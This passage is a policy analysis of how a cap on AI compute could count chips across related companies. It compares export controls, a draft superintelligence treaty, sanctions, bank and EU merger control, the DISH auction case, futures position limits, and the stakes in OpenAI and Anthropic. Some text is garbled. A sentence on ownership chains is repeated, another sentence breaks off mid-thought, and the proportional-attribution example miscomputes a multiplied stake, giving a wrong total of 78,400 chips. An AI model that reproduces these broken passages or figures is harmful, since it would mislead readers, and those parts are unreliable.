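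One clause let an owner headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close partners count chips toward the allowance of "a different entity" that would operate them. This made sense for a company that bought chips for others to run. But an owner could have spread its purchases over several operators' allowances, and the clause did not require the operators to be unrelated to the owner.

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS had approved in advance. A national validated end user could build up compute in each country where it had approval, up to a limit that rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion (about 320,000) in 2027. These amounts were separate from the 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) that BIS set for ordinary licenses to most other countries over the three years.

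BIS described the limit as "per-company", but the rule seems to have had no clause that counted affiliates as one company. Two subsidiaries of the same parent, each with its own approval in the same country, could therefore have claimed 40,000 H100s apiece in the first quarter. BIS would have known they were related, because approved companies had to report the chips of all their parents and subsidiaries. It would have had discretion to approve or refuse the second application.

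The rule also stopped counting chips toward the allocation once they were resold, so a company might have tried to free up room by selling chips to an affiliate and leasing them back. Limits on transfers would have made this harder, as would a requirement that an operator have its own approval if it did not own the chips.

The location limits applied to universal validated end users, which had to be headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners, or have their ultimate parent there. Such a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in those countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any other country. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could have put 250,000 in other countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four to use its full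 share.

To calculate the 25 percent of chips that could go elsewhere, BIS counted those "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities." Read literally, this leaves out sister companies, which share a parent but do not own each other. The same rule's exception for chip manufacturing expressly included "other subsidiaries of the same parent," so a court might have treated the difference as deliberate. A drafter can avoid that argument by defining the group once and using the definition throughout.

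Defining a group widely can make the location limits easier to meet, as it can with Larsen and Dean's cap on shares. A subsidiary with 100,000 chips, all outside the listed countries, breaks the 75 percent requirement if it is assessed separately, but the group meets the requirement exactly if the parent's 300,000 chips in the United States count too.

BIS regulated users mainly according to what they did with the chips. An approved company needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries, but it could rent chips to such a customer for running models. National validated end users also had to report their current customers. The rule didn't count rented chips toward a quantity limit for the customer, so it would have been a poor model for a cap on how much compute developers can use.

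### Limiting clusters instead of firms

Another option is to apply the limit to each cluster of chips, regardless of who owns it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does this for monitoring. It covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or can share a workload over a network.

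Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would form a covered cluster of 24 chips even if each server belonged to a different company. Governments would have to ensure that every covered cluster was in a declared facility open to inspection. They would also have to keep a register of the chips' locations and, where possible, serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice of transfers. Private owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely.

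A firm could still try to split the cluster itself, so the treaty would forbid dividing or reassigning chips to get below the threshold, and rotating smaller sets among sites to avoid monitoring. The threshold is also low enough that training below it would be slow. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty would ban new training runs.

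The treaty's cluster threshold triggers monitoring and sets no maximum size, but a legislature could turn it into a ceiling. A ceiling in the tens of thousands of chips would probably be easier to enforce than the treaty's threshold, because sites that large are hard to hide. The drafters think inspectors could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

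However, a ceiling on cluster size would not limit a firm's total number of chips. Under a ceiling of 100,000 chips, a developer could build and openly own ten clusters of that size in different places, giving it a million chips. It could not easily use them all for one training run, but it could run experiments on some and serve customers from others.

The reason to regulate the whole company is that researchers can discover a better method on one cluster and use it on the next, even when the clusters exchange no training data. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for frontier AI apply to the large developers instead of to individual models. The treaty's drafters would also restrict research directly, because limits on hardware are not enough. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls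 by a factor of three each year.

A cluster ceiling can also be too strict. Two unrelated companies that rent space in the same building would count as one cluster. Under a monitoring rule this is a small burden, since an inspector can visit both. Under a ceiling, one tenant's expansion could use up the compute allowed for both. Counting unrelated tenants separately would solve this, but the regulator would then have to decide which tenants are related, and developers would again have a reason to split into companies that look independent.

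The two approaches work better together. With a register of clusters, the regulator would know where the chips are, and each entry could list their owner, operator and main user. The regulator could then add up each user's chips across all clusters and compare the total with the company's cap. But if a developer rents through three companies, the register will list three users, and the regulator will still need a test for whether they are one firm.

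## Choosing the test for when two companies count as one

If a register of chips lists three users with 90,000 chips each, the regulator has to decide whether to compare the cap with 90,000 or with 270,000. It can use an ownership test, which depends on whether a stake reaches a threshold, usually half, or a control test, which depends on who can direct the company.

An ownership test and a control test can each count two companies as one when the other would not. A developer might own 49 percent of a company, choose its managers and decide what runs on all its chips. Only a control test would count them as one. A pension fund might own 60 percent of an AI company's capital but leave every decision to the founders, whose shares carry more votes. An ownership test based on capital would still count the fund and the company as one.

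### The 50 percent rule in sanctions and export controls

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury agency that administers sanctions, uses a simple ownership test. When OFAC blocks a person or company, Americans must freeze its property and stop dealing with it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends these rules to any company that is at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked persons, even if OFAC has never named the company. OFAC adds blocked persons' stakes together, so the rules also cover a company in which two blocked persons own 25 percent each.

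The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this test for export controls in the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods, which can include AI chips. Before the rule, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could therefore set up new foreign companies to get around the restrictions, and BIS had to keep publishing rules to add those companies to the list.

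The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent. In BIS's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to C. C also owns half of Company D, so the rule covers D as well.

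The rule does not cover control without ownership. If a listed company owns 40 percent of another company and picks its whole board, the restrictions do not automatically apply to the second company. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag" that calls for more checks, and it can still add the second company to the list by name. The rule also leaves out US companies, even those that a listed party owns outright, according to National Law Review.

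Even this simple test creates work for exporters, who can no longer rely on a list of names. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, get a license or find an exception that applies. Exporters are liable even for mistakes they did not know they were making. Still, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected few extra license applications, and its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimates that a year without the rule would avoid 245 of them.

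BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, after about six weeks in force, and has since extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the date matches the end of the US-China trade truce. Under the truce, the United States suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare-earth mineral exports (Mondaq, 2026). The suspension covers affiliates of listed parties from every country (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A cap that defined affiliates by reference to this rule would have lost its definition in a negotiation about minerals, so a drafter should write the definition into the cap itself.

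Two other features of the test need changing before it can be used for a compute cap. Excluding US companies would exempt most of the largest AI developers' subsidiaries, so a cap should cover both domestic and foreign companies. The rule also adds the stakes of all listed owners, which suits a blacklist because an exporter only needs to know whether a customer is restricted, not which owner caused the restriction. A compute regulator has to know which firm's total the chips count toward. If two unrelated developers own 35 and 15 percent of a data center company, their stakes add up to 50 percent even though neither owns half. The regulator should therefore add stakes only when members of the same group hold them.

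### Following ownership down a chain

Suppose company A owns 60 percent of company B, which owns 60 percent of company C. There are two ways to decide whether A and C count as one company.

If company A owns 60 percent of B, and B owns 60 percent of C, there are two ways to test whether A and C belong to the same group. One is to multiply the shares, which gives A an indirect interest in C of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 percent. This is below half. The other is to test each link separately. A owns more than half of B, and B owns more than half of C, so all three belong to one group.

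The difference matters if each company has 40,000 chips and the cap is 100,000. Testing each link puts all three companies in one group with 120,000 chips, which is over the cap. Multiplying groups A with B and B with C, but never all three together. Each group then has 80,000 chips, so the whole chain would comply even though A may be able to direct every chip in it. Counting each company's chips in proportion to A's interest doesn't solve this either, because A's total would be 78,400 (40,000 + 24,000 + 14,400).

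Multiplying the ownership stakes correctly shows who receives the profits. If C pays out $100 to its shareholders and B passes on its share, A receives $36. Direct attribution of farm payments also works this way. But voting power doesn't shrink this way. If shares carry equal votes, A can choose B's board, and B's board can cast all of B's votes in C.

If the test multiplies ownership shares along a chain of companies, a firm could exploit it by adding layers. A firm with 60 percent at every link would keep a majority at each step, but its multiplied interest would fall to 36 percent after two links, 21.6 percent after three and about 13 percent after four. OFAC and BIS avoid this by testing each link separately. In the BIS example, multiplying the shares gives A and B a combined interest of only 25 percent in D, but the Affiliates Rule still covers D.

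The regulator should also add up all the stakes that a group holds in the same company. If A owns 30 percent of C directly and 60 percent of B, and B owns another 25 percent of C, the group holds 55 percent of C. Multiplying B's stake by A's 60 percent share of B would give A only 45 percent.

Testing each ownership link separately can still miss a relationship that multiplying the stakes would find. Suppose A owns 45 percent of B and 30 percent of C, and B owns 60 percent of C. A is entitled to 57 percent of C's profits, but because it doesn't own half of B, a pure 50 percent test counts only its direct stake in C. If B's other shareholders are small and passive, A could control both B and C, which only a control test would detect.

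### How US bank regulators test for control

US bank law has used a mix of ownership and control tests for decades. Companies that control banks face capital requirements, inspections and limits on their other businesses, so investors often want a large stake without being treated as owners. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) sets out the three steps for deciding whether one company controls another:

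1. Does it own, control or have the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares?
2. If not, does it control the election of a majority of the directors?
3. If not, does it have a "controlling influence" over management or policies?

An investor controls a bank if the answer at any step is yes. The first two steps date from 1956. Congress added the third, controlling influence, in 1970 because an investor could structure a stake to stay below both limits and still direct the bank. The Federal Reserve can find a controlling influence even if the investor could not decide the outcome of an important matter.

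For years, investors had trouble predicting how the Fed would apply the third step. In 2020 the Fed published a set of presumptions that combine a small voting stake with other ties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) gives the full list, and the main ones are:

| Share of any class of votes | The Fed presumes control if the investor also has any of these |
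|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | A quarter of the board; power to make or block major decisions; its own employee or director as chief executive; two of its people in senior management; business worth at least 10 percent of the company's revenue or expenses; certain contractual rights that limit the company's decisions |
| 10 percent or more | More than a quarter of a board committee that can bind the company; business worth at least 5 percent of revenue or expenses, or any business on terms that are not market terms |
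| 15 percent or more | The chair of the board; one of its people in senior management; business worth at least 2 percent of revenue or expenses |

The conditions are cumulative, so an investor with 15 percent of the votes must also avoid the ties in the first two rows. Whatever the investor's voting stake, the Fed presumes control if the investor holds a third of the company's total equity, includes the company in its consolidated accounts, or runs it under a management contract. The Fed presumes that an investor does not have control if it holds less than 10 percent of every class of voting securities and has none of these ties.

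Another presumption covers investors that reduce their stakes. If an investor controlled a company through its votes or board appointments in the past two years and still holds at least 15 percent of any class of voting shares, the Fed presumes that it remains in control. An exception applies if an unrelated owner holds at least half of every class. For a compute cap, a similar presumption would stop a developer from selling most of a subsidiary to many small investors and immediately treating it as a separate company.

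Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the investor can contest a presumption of control by submitting its contracts and other evidence about the relationship. If the Fed still finds a controlling influence, it can tell the investor to end that influence or apply for permission to keep it. The Fed can also find control based on other facts when no presumption applies, but it has said it generally does not expect to.

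Formal proceedings are rare. According to Goodwin (2020), investors treat the presumptions as bright lines and arrange their stakes and business relationships to stay under them. This lets investors plan without a hearing, but a determined investor can still stay just short of triggering the presumptions. That is harder than selling 2 percent of a company to go from 51 to 49 percent, because the investor also has to give up directors, managers, contracts or business.

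The Fed's test would be strict for data centers, as Meta's 20 percent stake in the Hyperion venture shows. If the stake carries votes, the test would presume that Meta controls the venture once Meta becomes its main tenant, because the rent would far exceed the threshold of 2 percent of the venture's revenue. A 50 percent ownership test would treat the two as separate companies.

The same approach could give a strange result for Valor, which leases chips to SpaceX. If Valor's stake of about 7.3 percent in SpaceX includes 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and the lease payments reach 10 percent of SpaceX's expenses, the Fed's test would presume that Valor controls SpaceX. SpaceX could probably rebut this easily, but a drafter still should not copy the list unchanged. Bank law is meant to keep commercial companies from influencing banks, so it treats even a little influence as a problem,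 while the purpose of a compute cap depends on who can direct the chips.

Low thresholds also group unrelated companies together. If a cloud provider counts as controlling two rival AI developers because it owns 6 percent of each and sells them computing, the rivals become affiliates and their chips count toward one cap, even if neither can use the other's. Commenters on the Fed's proposal had a related worry, that low thresholds would discourage banks from investing in technology start-ups.

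### Decisive influence in EU merger control

EU merger law uses a stricter test for control. Under the Merger Regulation of 2004, a company controls another if rights, contracts or other means allow it to exercise "decisive influence" over it. The European Commission looks at who can determine the company's strategy, including its budget, business plan and senior appointments. An investor whose only influence is that the chief executive listens to its advice would not meet this test.

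A minority owner can have decisive influence if many other shareholders don't vote. Suppose an investor has 40 percent of the votes, and the shareholders who usually come to meetings, including the investor, have 70 percent. The investor then casts 40/70, or about 57 percent, of the votes at those meetings. The Commission looks at attendance in earlier years to judge whether the investor is likely to keep having a majority.

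A shareholder can control a company with less than half of its votes. In 2003 the energy company Electrabel raised its stake in Compagnie Nationale du Rhône, a French electricity producer, to 49.95 percent of the shares and 47.92 percent of the votes. The European Commission found that Electrabel had gained control because the other shareholders were too scattered to outvote it. In 2009 the Commission fined Electrabel €20 million for not reporting the acquisition beforehand, and the EU courts upheld the fine. The same stake would fall below the threshold in the Affiliates Rule.

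To decide whether a merger is large enough to review under EU law, the Commission adds up the yearly sales of each company's group. For this calculation, the regulation replaces decisive influence with a more mechanical list. Two companies are in the same group if one has more than half of the other's capital or assets, more than half of its votes, the power to appoint more than half of its board, or the right to manage its affairs. The total therefore includes sales by parents, subsidiaries and sister companies.

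This is one of the closest models for a compute cap, because it adds a quantity across related companies and compares the total with a threshold. It suggests that most of the adding can use facts that companies and regulators can check quickly. However, the drafter should change "more than half" to "half or more" to close the loophole that the six relatives used with their 15 farm corporations. The drafter would then need a separate provision on shared control to set how a company's chips count when two owners each hold exactly half.

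### DISH and its two bidding partners

A dispute over US radio spectrum shows how a regulator can find one firm behind companies that look independent. In the auction that ended in January 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave small businesses a 25 percent discount on their winning bids if their average yearly revenue was no more than $15 million. The FCC also counted the revenue of their affiliates and controlling owners. The satellite television company DISH had revenue of about $14 billion a year, so it could not itself qualify.

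Two new companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, claimed the discount. DISH owned 85 percent of the equity in each through subsidiaries and supplied nearly all the money. Separate managing companies held the other 15 percent and had formal control.

Northstar won licenses for $7.845 billion and SNR for $5.482 billion, before discounts:

| | Winning bids | 25 percent discount | Price after discount |
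|---|---|---|---|
| Northstar | $7.845 billion | $1.961 billion | $5.884 billion |
| SNR | $5.482 billion | $1.371 billion | $4.112 billion |
| Total | $13.327 billion | $3.332 billion | $9.995 billion |

In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies in practice, so it added DISH's revenue to theirs and refused the discounts. Since the 1960s the FCC has used a six-part test for control, based on who has unrestricted use of the facilities, runs daily operations, makes policy decisions, hires and fires, pays the bills and receives the profits. DISH's contracts gave it a large role in building and running the networks, and the smaller companies depended on it for money.

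The companies paid full price to keep some licenses and gave up 197 others, paying about $516 million in interim penalties on those. They also sued, and in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the FCC could treat DISH as in control, but found that the FCC had not given fair notice that it would deny the companies a chance to fix their contracts. The FCC then gave them that chance, but decided in 2020 that the revised contracts still left DISH in control. The same court upheld that decision in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

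A 50 percent equity test would have counted DISH and both companies as one, because DISH held 85 percent of the equity in each, but a test based only on formal voting control would not have. The drafter therefore has to say whether "50 percent" means votes, capital or a right to profits, and the safest choice is to make 50 percent of any one of them enough.

DISH could also have sold most of its stake and kept the contracts, and then only the six questions would have revealed the arrangement. These questions adapt well to compute. The regulator can ask who may use the chips without permission, who runs the machines, who decides which models to train, who chooses the staff, who funds the company and who gets the resulting models.

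The case took more than eight years from the end of the auction to the last appeal. DISH's partners had to pay full price for the licenses they kept, so they did not benefit from the discount during the delay. A compute regulator needs a similar protection, because a developer that could keep using its extra chips until the last appeal could train several generations of models before losing.

### Affiliates in AI statutes

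State AI laws already use the term "affiliate," but they do little to stop firms from splitting up to evade compute limits. California's SB 53 of 2025 applies its strictest duties to "large frontier developers." These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

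This definition would stop a developer from moving its sales into a sister company to stay under $500 million. But the law sets no ownership percentage and doesn't list the facts that show control. A regulator using the same definition would have to rely on other areas of law to decide whether a 49 percent stake counts as control, and the developer would have good reason to dispute the decision.

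New York's RAISE Act, in the version the state finalized in 2026, and Illinois SB 315 also add up revenue across affiliates. The RAISE Act's first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, came closer to counting compute because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. None of the three laws adds up the compute that affiliates hold or use. A drafter can borrow the laws' basic wording, but has to supply a definition of control and a rule for adding up affiliates' compute.

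The incentives are different too. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold takes on reporting and safety duties, which cost little compared with its spending on chips. Under a compute cap, a dispute over one affiliate could decide whether a company gets another 100,000 chips, so companies and their lawyers would examine the word "control" much more closely.

### Combining certainty and reach

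An ownership test is cheap to apply because it depends only on who owns the shares, but that also makes it cheap to escape. Suppose a developer sets up a company to hold 100,000 chips and sets the rent it pays for them so that the company earns only $10 million a year in profit. If the developer sells 51 percent of the company to a friendly investor, it gives up about $5.1 million a year in profit. Under a cap that uses only a 50 percent ownership test, the sale lets the developer add another 100,000 chips.

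A control test catches that sale but makes it harder for honest companies to tell whether they count as one firm. An investor might put money into a data center company and learn two years later that the regulator counts the two as one. If together they exceed the cap, one of them has to switch off chips that customers are using. The uncertainty could also favor the largest firms, which can afford lawyers to help them deal with it.

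OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) tells companies to look past legal form when a blocked person seems to have given up property only on paper. One warning sign is that the person stays involved in managing or using the property. Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that this makes the 50 percent rule less of a bright line, because a blocked person's ability to direct an entity may now be enough to block that entity. The firm notes that OFAC penalized companies that had relied on legal advice based on the earlier guidance.

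The complaint about notice is fair, because OFAC promised certainty with one test and then relied on another without saying how the two relate. Davis Polk's clients naturally prefer a clear rule, though, and OFAC had strong facts in some of these cases. For example, it fined the investment firm GVA Capital about $216 million for managing a sanctioned Russian's money through his nephew, whom the firm knew to be a proxy, and for failing to comply with a subpoena. To give firms fair notice, the cap should include both tests from the beginning and state which one is decisive.

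The first part should be a short list of bright lines. Two entities belong to the same group if one of them:

- holds 50 percent or more of the other's votes, capital or rights to profits;
- can appoint or remove half or more of its board;
- has the right to manage it, for example as a general partner or under a management contract; or
- includes it in consolidated accounts.

The regulator should test each link in a chain of ownership, count all the stakes that members of one group hold, and include sister companies. The facts needed for this appear in share registers, contracts and audited accounts, so they should settle most cases. A passive investor linked to a company only by ownership could ask for an exemption by showing that it has no say over the chips. BIS similarly let affiliates request exclusion under the Affiliates Rule.

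Under the second part of the test, the regulator should presume that an investor with a stake between 10 and 50 percent controls the company if the investor also provides most of its funding, uses most of its chips, fills its senior positions or can veto its other customers. The range is a judgment, since nobody has tested thresholds for a compute cap. Starting at 10 percent instead of 5 would exclude many small investors, and who uses the chips is more relevant than whether a business tie is worth 2 percent of revenue. The presumption would not cover an ordinary cloud customer that owns no shares, although the chips it rents may still count toward its own total.

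A company should be able to rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that another shareholder always outvotes it, or that it uses most of the chips only because a long-standing customer left. The company has the contracts and the voting records, so it should have to produce them.

The third part is a general control test for all other cases, including companies in which the developer owns no stake. The EU's "decisive influence" is a better standard for this than the Fed's "controlling influence", because it depends on who can determine a company's strategy, not just who has a voice in it. Adapting the six questions from the DISH case to chips would make clear to companies what evidence matters. Without this third part, a developer could fund three companies through loans, write their research plans and still be formally unrelated to all of them.

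The regulator should offer binding rulings in advance, with a deadline for answering, so that the general test doesn't deter ordinary investors. If a company disclosed the facts and reasonably relied on the bright lines, but the regulator later finds control, the company should get time to reduce its chips and face no penalty for exceeding the limit before the finding. A company that concealed the facts should get neither the extra time nor the protection from penalties. Once the regulator finds control, the group should have to stop adding chips during any appeal.

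## Counting joint ventures, minority stakes and consortia

A control test is clear when one developer runs another company by itself. But if two developers each own half of a data center company, the 50 percent bright line puts that company in both groups. Applied mechanically, the line could even combine the two developers into one firm, because each is linked to the same company. The aggregation rule should therefore state that co-owning a company does not join its owners to each other. It must also specify how many of the shared company's chips count against each owner.

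### Three ways to divide a shared company's chips

Suppose developers A and B each use 60,000 chips of their own under a cap of 100,000. They set up a joint venture with another 60,000 chips. A owns 45 percent of it, B 35 percent, and a pension fund 20 percent. A and B must agree on its budget and managers, so they control it jointly, while the fund has no say.

The regulator could count the venture's chips in full against each controlling partner, in proportion to each owner's equity, or in equal parts among the controlling partners:

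| Method | Against A | Against B | Against the fund | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| By equity | 27,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| In equal parts | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

Full attribution counts every chip twice here, and *n* times if there are *n* controlling partners. It brings A and B to 120,000 chips each, so both break the cap. Both comply under the other two methods.

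Those two methods undercount a firm that uses more than its share of the venture's chips. If A runs its own jobs on all of them, it uses 120,000 chips in total, but its count is only 87,000 by equity or 90,000 in equal parts. Full attribution puts A over the cap, but it does the same to B, which uses only 60,000.

Counting by equity has two further weaknesses. The fund's 12,000 chips count against an investor that develops no AI, so in practice they don't use up any developer's limit. A could also lower its count by selling most of its shares while keeping its machine time. Dividing the chips equally is harder to manipulate, because A can shrink its portion only by giving more partners a real veto. Still, A may know friendly companies that would accept a veto and never use it.

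Any of the three methods would stop the simplest scheme, in which firms already at the cap set up a joint company, because counting even a small share of that company's chips toward each firm's total would put the firm over the cap.

### How EU merger law divides a joint venture

EU merger law divides a joint venture's sales equally among the separate groups that control it. Article 5(4) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the Merger Regulation, lists the related companies whose sales the European Commission adds up. The Commission counts each listed company's sales in full, even if several members of the same group control that company together.

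Article 5(5) covers a company that the merging firms control jointly. The Commission excludes the venture's sales to the merging firms and their groups, then divides the remaining sales equally between the firms. If a venture of two merging firms sells €900 million a year, €300 million of it to their groups, the Commission adds €300 million to each firm's total, even if one of them owns more of the venture. When a merging firm controls a venture jointly with an outside company, the Commission's practice is to divide the sales equally among the controlling companies and count the merging firm's portion. Equal division makes sense for control, because a partner with 35 percent and a veto can block a decision just as well as one with 45 percent.

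The Commission's first step is to leave out a joint venture's sales to its parents, to avoid counting the same business twice. A drafter of a compute cap should not copy this step, because the chips that a venture rents to its parents are the most important ones to count. Leaving them out would exempt a venture that served only its parents.

When deciding whether it can review a deal, the Commission also counts the sales of a joint venture's parents if they are behind the deal. It counted both parents' sales when a cement company owned jointly by HeidelbergCement and Schwenk tried to buy a competitor's Croatian business. The parents argued that the deal was too small for EU review, but the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's approach in a 2020 judgment, which Noerr's *Turnover calculation of joint ventures in EU merger control* (2020) discusses.

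For a compute cap, the best solution is to keep counting chips against whoever uses them by default, and to divide only the rest, such as idle chips, equally among the controlling partners. If the venture has no reliable record of which partner used which chips, all its chips count in full against each partner, which gives the partners a good reason to keep records. The difference between counting by use and dividing all the chips equally could be large for a project such as Stargate, which Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes as a $500 billion data center program that OpenAI is pursuing with Oracle and SoftBank. If three partners jointly controlled a site and OpenAI used every chip in it, dividing all the chips equally would count only a third of them against OpenAI.

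### Minority stakes and the limits on futures trading

A small shareholder usually receives part of a company's profits but has no say over its chips. US futures regulators limit how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as wheat. Because a trader could evade the limit by holding contracts through several companies, regulators have long had to decide how large a stake in a company must be before its contracts count toward the trader's limit.

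Under the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a trader must add up all positions whose trading it controls and all positions of any company in which it owns 10 percent or more. It must also add the positions of anyone it acts with under an "express or implied agreement or understanding." An owner counts the company's whole position, not just its own share. An investor that owns 10 percent of three companies that each hold 2,000 contracts must count 6,000 contracts toward its own limit.

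Asset managers objected that this would catch passive investments. According to Markets Media's *Aggrieved over aggregation*, they feared having to add up the positions of operating companies whose trading they did not control. In 2016 the CFTC adopted an exemption for owners that trade independently of the companies they own. To qualify, according to Cadwalader (2016), the owner and the company may not know each other's trading decisions and must trade on separately developed systems. They must also enforce written procedures that keep their trades secret from each other. They may not share employees who control trading, and they may not share risk systems that reveal trading strategy.

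An owner cannot qualify for the exemption by ignoring information it could see, because the CFTC treats it as aware of the other company's activities if it can in effect control that company or "routinely has access to relevant information." Traders claim the exemption by filing a notice, and CME Group's *Position Limits* explains that they must be able to prove on request that they meet the conditions.

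The CFTC set no upper limit on ownership, so even a wholly owned subsidiary can qualify for its independence exemption. That is reasonable for futures, where the danger is that two companies will coordinate their trades. It would defeat a compute cap, because a parent could set up five independent laboratories, each with its own cap, and later combine their best work. Google ran two largely separate AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. An independence exemption for compute should therefore be open only to owners with a stake of less than 50 percent.

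The ban on knowledge also needs loosening, because a cloud company that owns part of its tenant will always know how many chips the tenant rents. A version for compute could require that:

- neither company helps decide what the other trains, or when;
- neither uses the other's training code, unpublished research or unreleased weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for its own development;
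- nobody who allocates compute at one company works for the other; and
- both enforce these separations in writing and let the regulator inspect them.

### The stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest cloud companies own substantial minority stakes in two of the leading AI developers. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27 percent in October 2025 to 25 percent in June 2026 and about 24 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). OpenAI has since reportedly raised more money (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), but that round would reduce Microsoft's stake by only about 0.2 percentage points if Microsoft did not take part.

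Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Anthropic (2026) later announced that its underwriters had bought another 147 million shares. If the prospectus percentages exclude those shares, each stake is smaller by less than 0.2 percentage points.

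Applying each threshold to the share of capital gives these results:

| Stake | 10 percent test | 25 percent test | 50 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI, 24% | One firm | Separate | Separate |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 14.6% | One firm | Separate | Separate |
| Google in Anthropic, 13.4% | One firm | Separate | Separate |

The 10 percent test would treat Anthropic as one firm with Amazon and also as one firm with Google. If the rule follows links from company to company, all three would share one cap, although they sell competing models. If it doesn't, Anthropic's chips would count in full against both Amazon's and Google's caps.

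The 25 percent test counts them all as separate firms, but Microsoft is very close to the line. The two companies would have counted as one firm in October 2025 and as two by September 2026, without any change in who ran which chips. Amazon could also come close. It holds notes convertible into shares, and Lichtenberg reports that full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. A 12 percent ownership limit now blocks further conversion, but Amazon can waive it. Google has a similar limit of 14.99 percent, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). A regulator should treat such notes as already converted if the holder can remove the limit by itself.

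A test based on votes instead of capital would keep Amazon and Google separate from Anthropic at every threshold, because their shares have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the general votes, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Under the bright lines proposed earlier, the company and the trust would belong to Anthropic's group, but including them would add nothing to the group's count unless one of them also controlled another company with chips.

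The Federal Reserve's presumptions would be much stricter for Microsoft. At a voting stake of this size, business worth 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue or expenses is enough to trigger a presumption of control. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in a single quarter. OpenAI would have to spend more than $500 billion a quarter for that amount to fall below 2 percent of its expenses. If Microsoft's shares carry ordinary votes, it would therefore be presumed to control OpenAI under the Fed's test.

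That would be the wrong result for a compute cap unless Microsoft also has a say over what OpenAI trains. For stakes between 10 and 50 percent, the independence conditions should decide the outcome. Supplying most of a company's funding would be one reason to presume control, but no single cloud company seems to have done so. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $33 billion, while the public offering alone raised more than $80 billion.

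### Firms that depend on each other

Two firms can act as one without owning any part of each other. Bank regulators worry about this because a bank that lends to ten borrowers has not spread its risk if all ten would fail together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, therefore limits a bank's exposure to any group of "connected counterparties" to 25 percent of its core capital.

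Borrowers are connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably leave the other unable to repay. Signs of this economic dependence include one borrower getting at least half of its income from the other, one guaranteeing the other's debts, and both relying on the same lender with no replacement available. A parts maker that sells 70 percent of its output to one car company could count as connected to it. Banks have to check for economic dependence only when their exposure to a borrower exceeds 5 percent of core capital.

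AI developers and cloud companies are close to this kind of relationship. In 2025 Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the compute. But Reuters put Anthropic's long-term commitments at more than $417 billion by early 2026, so neither cloud company seems to account for half of that. In the other direction, OpenAI supplied only about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter Bishop describes.

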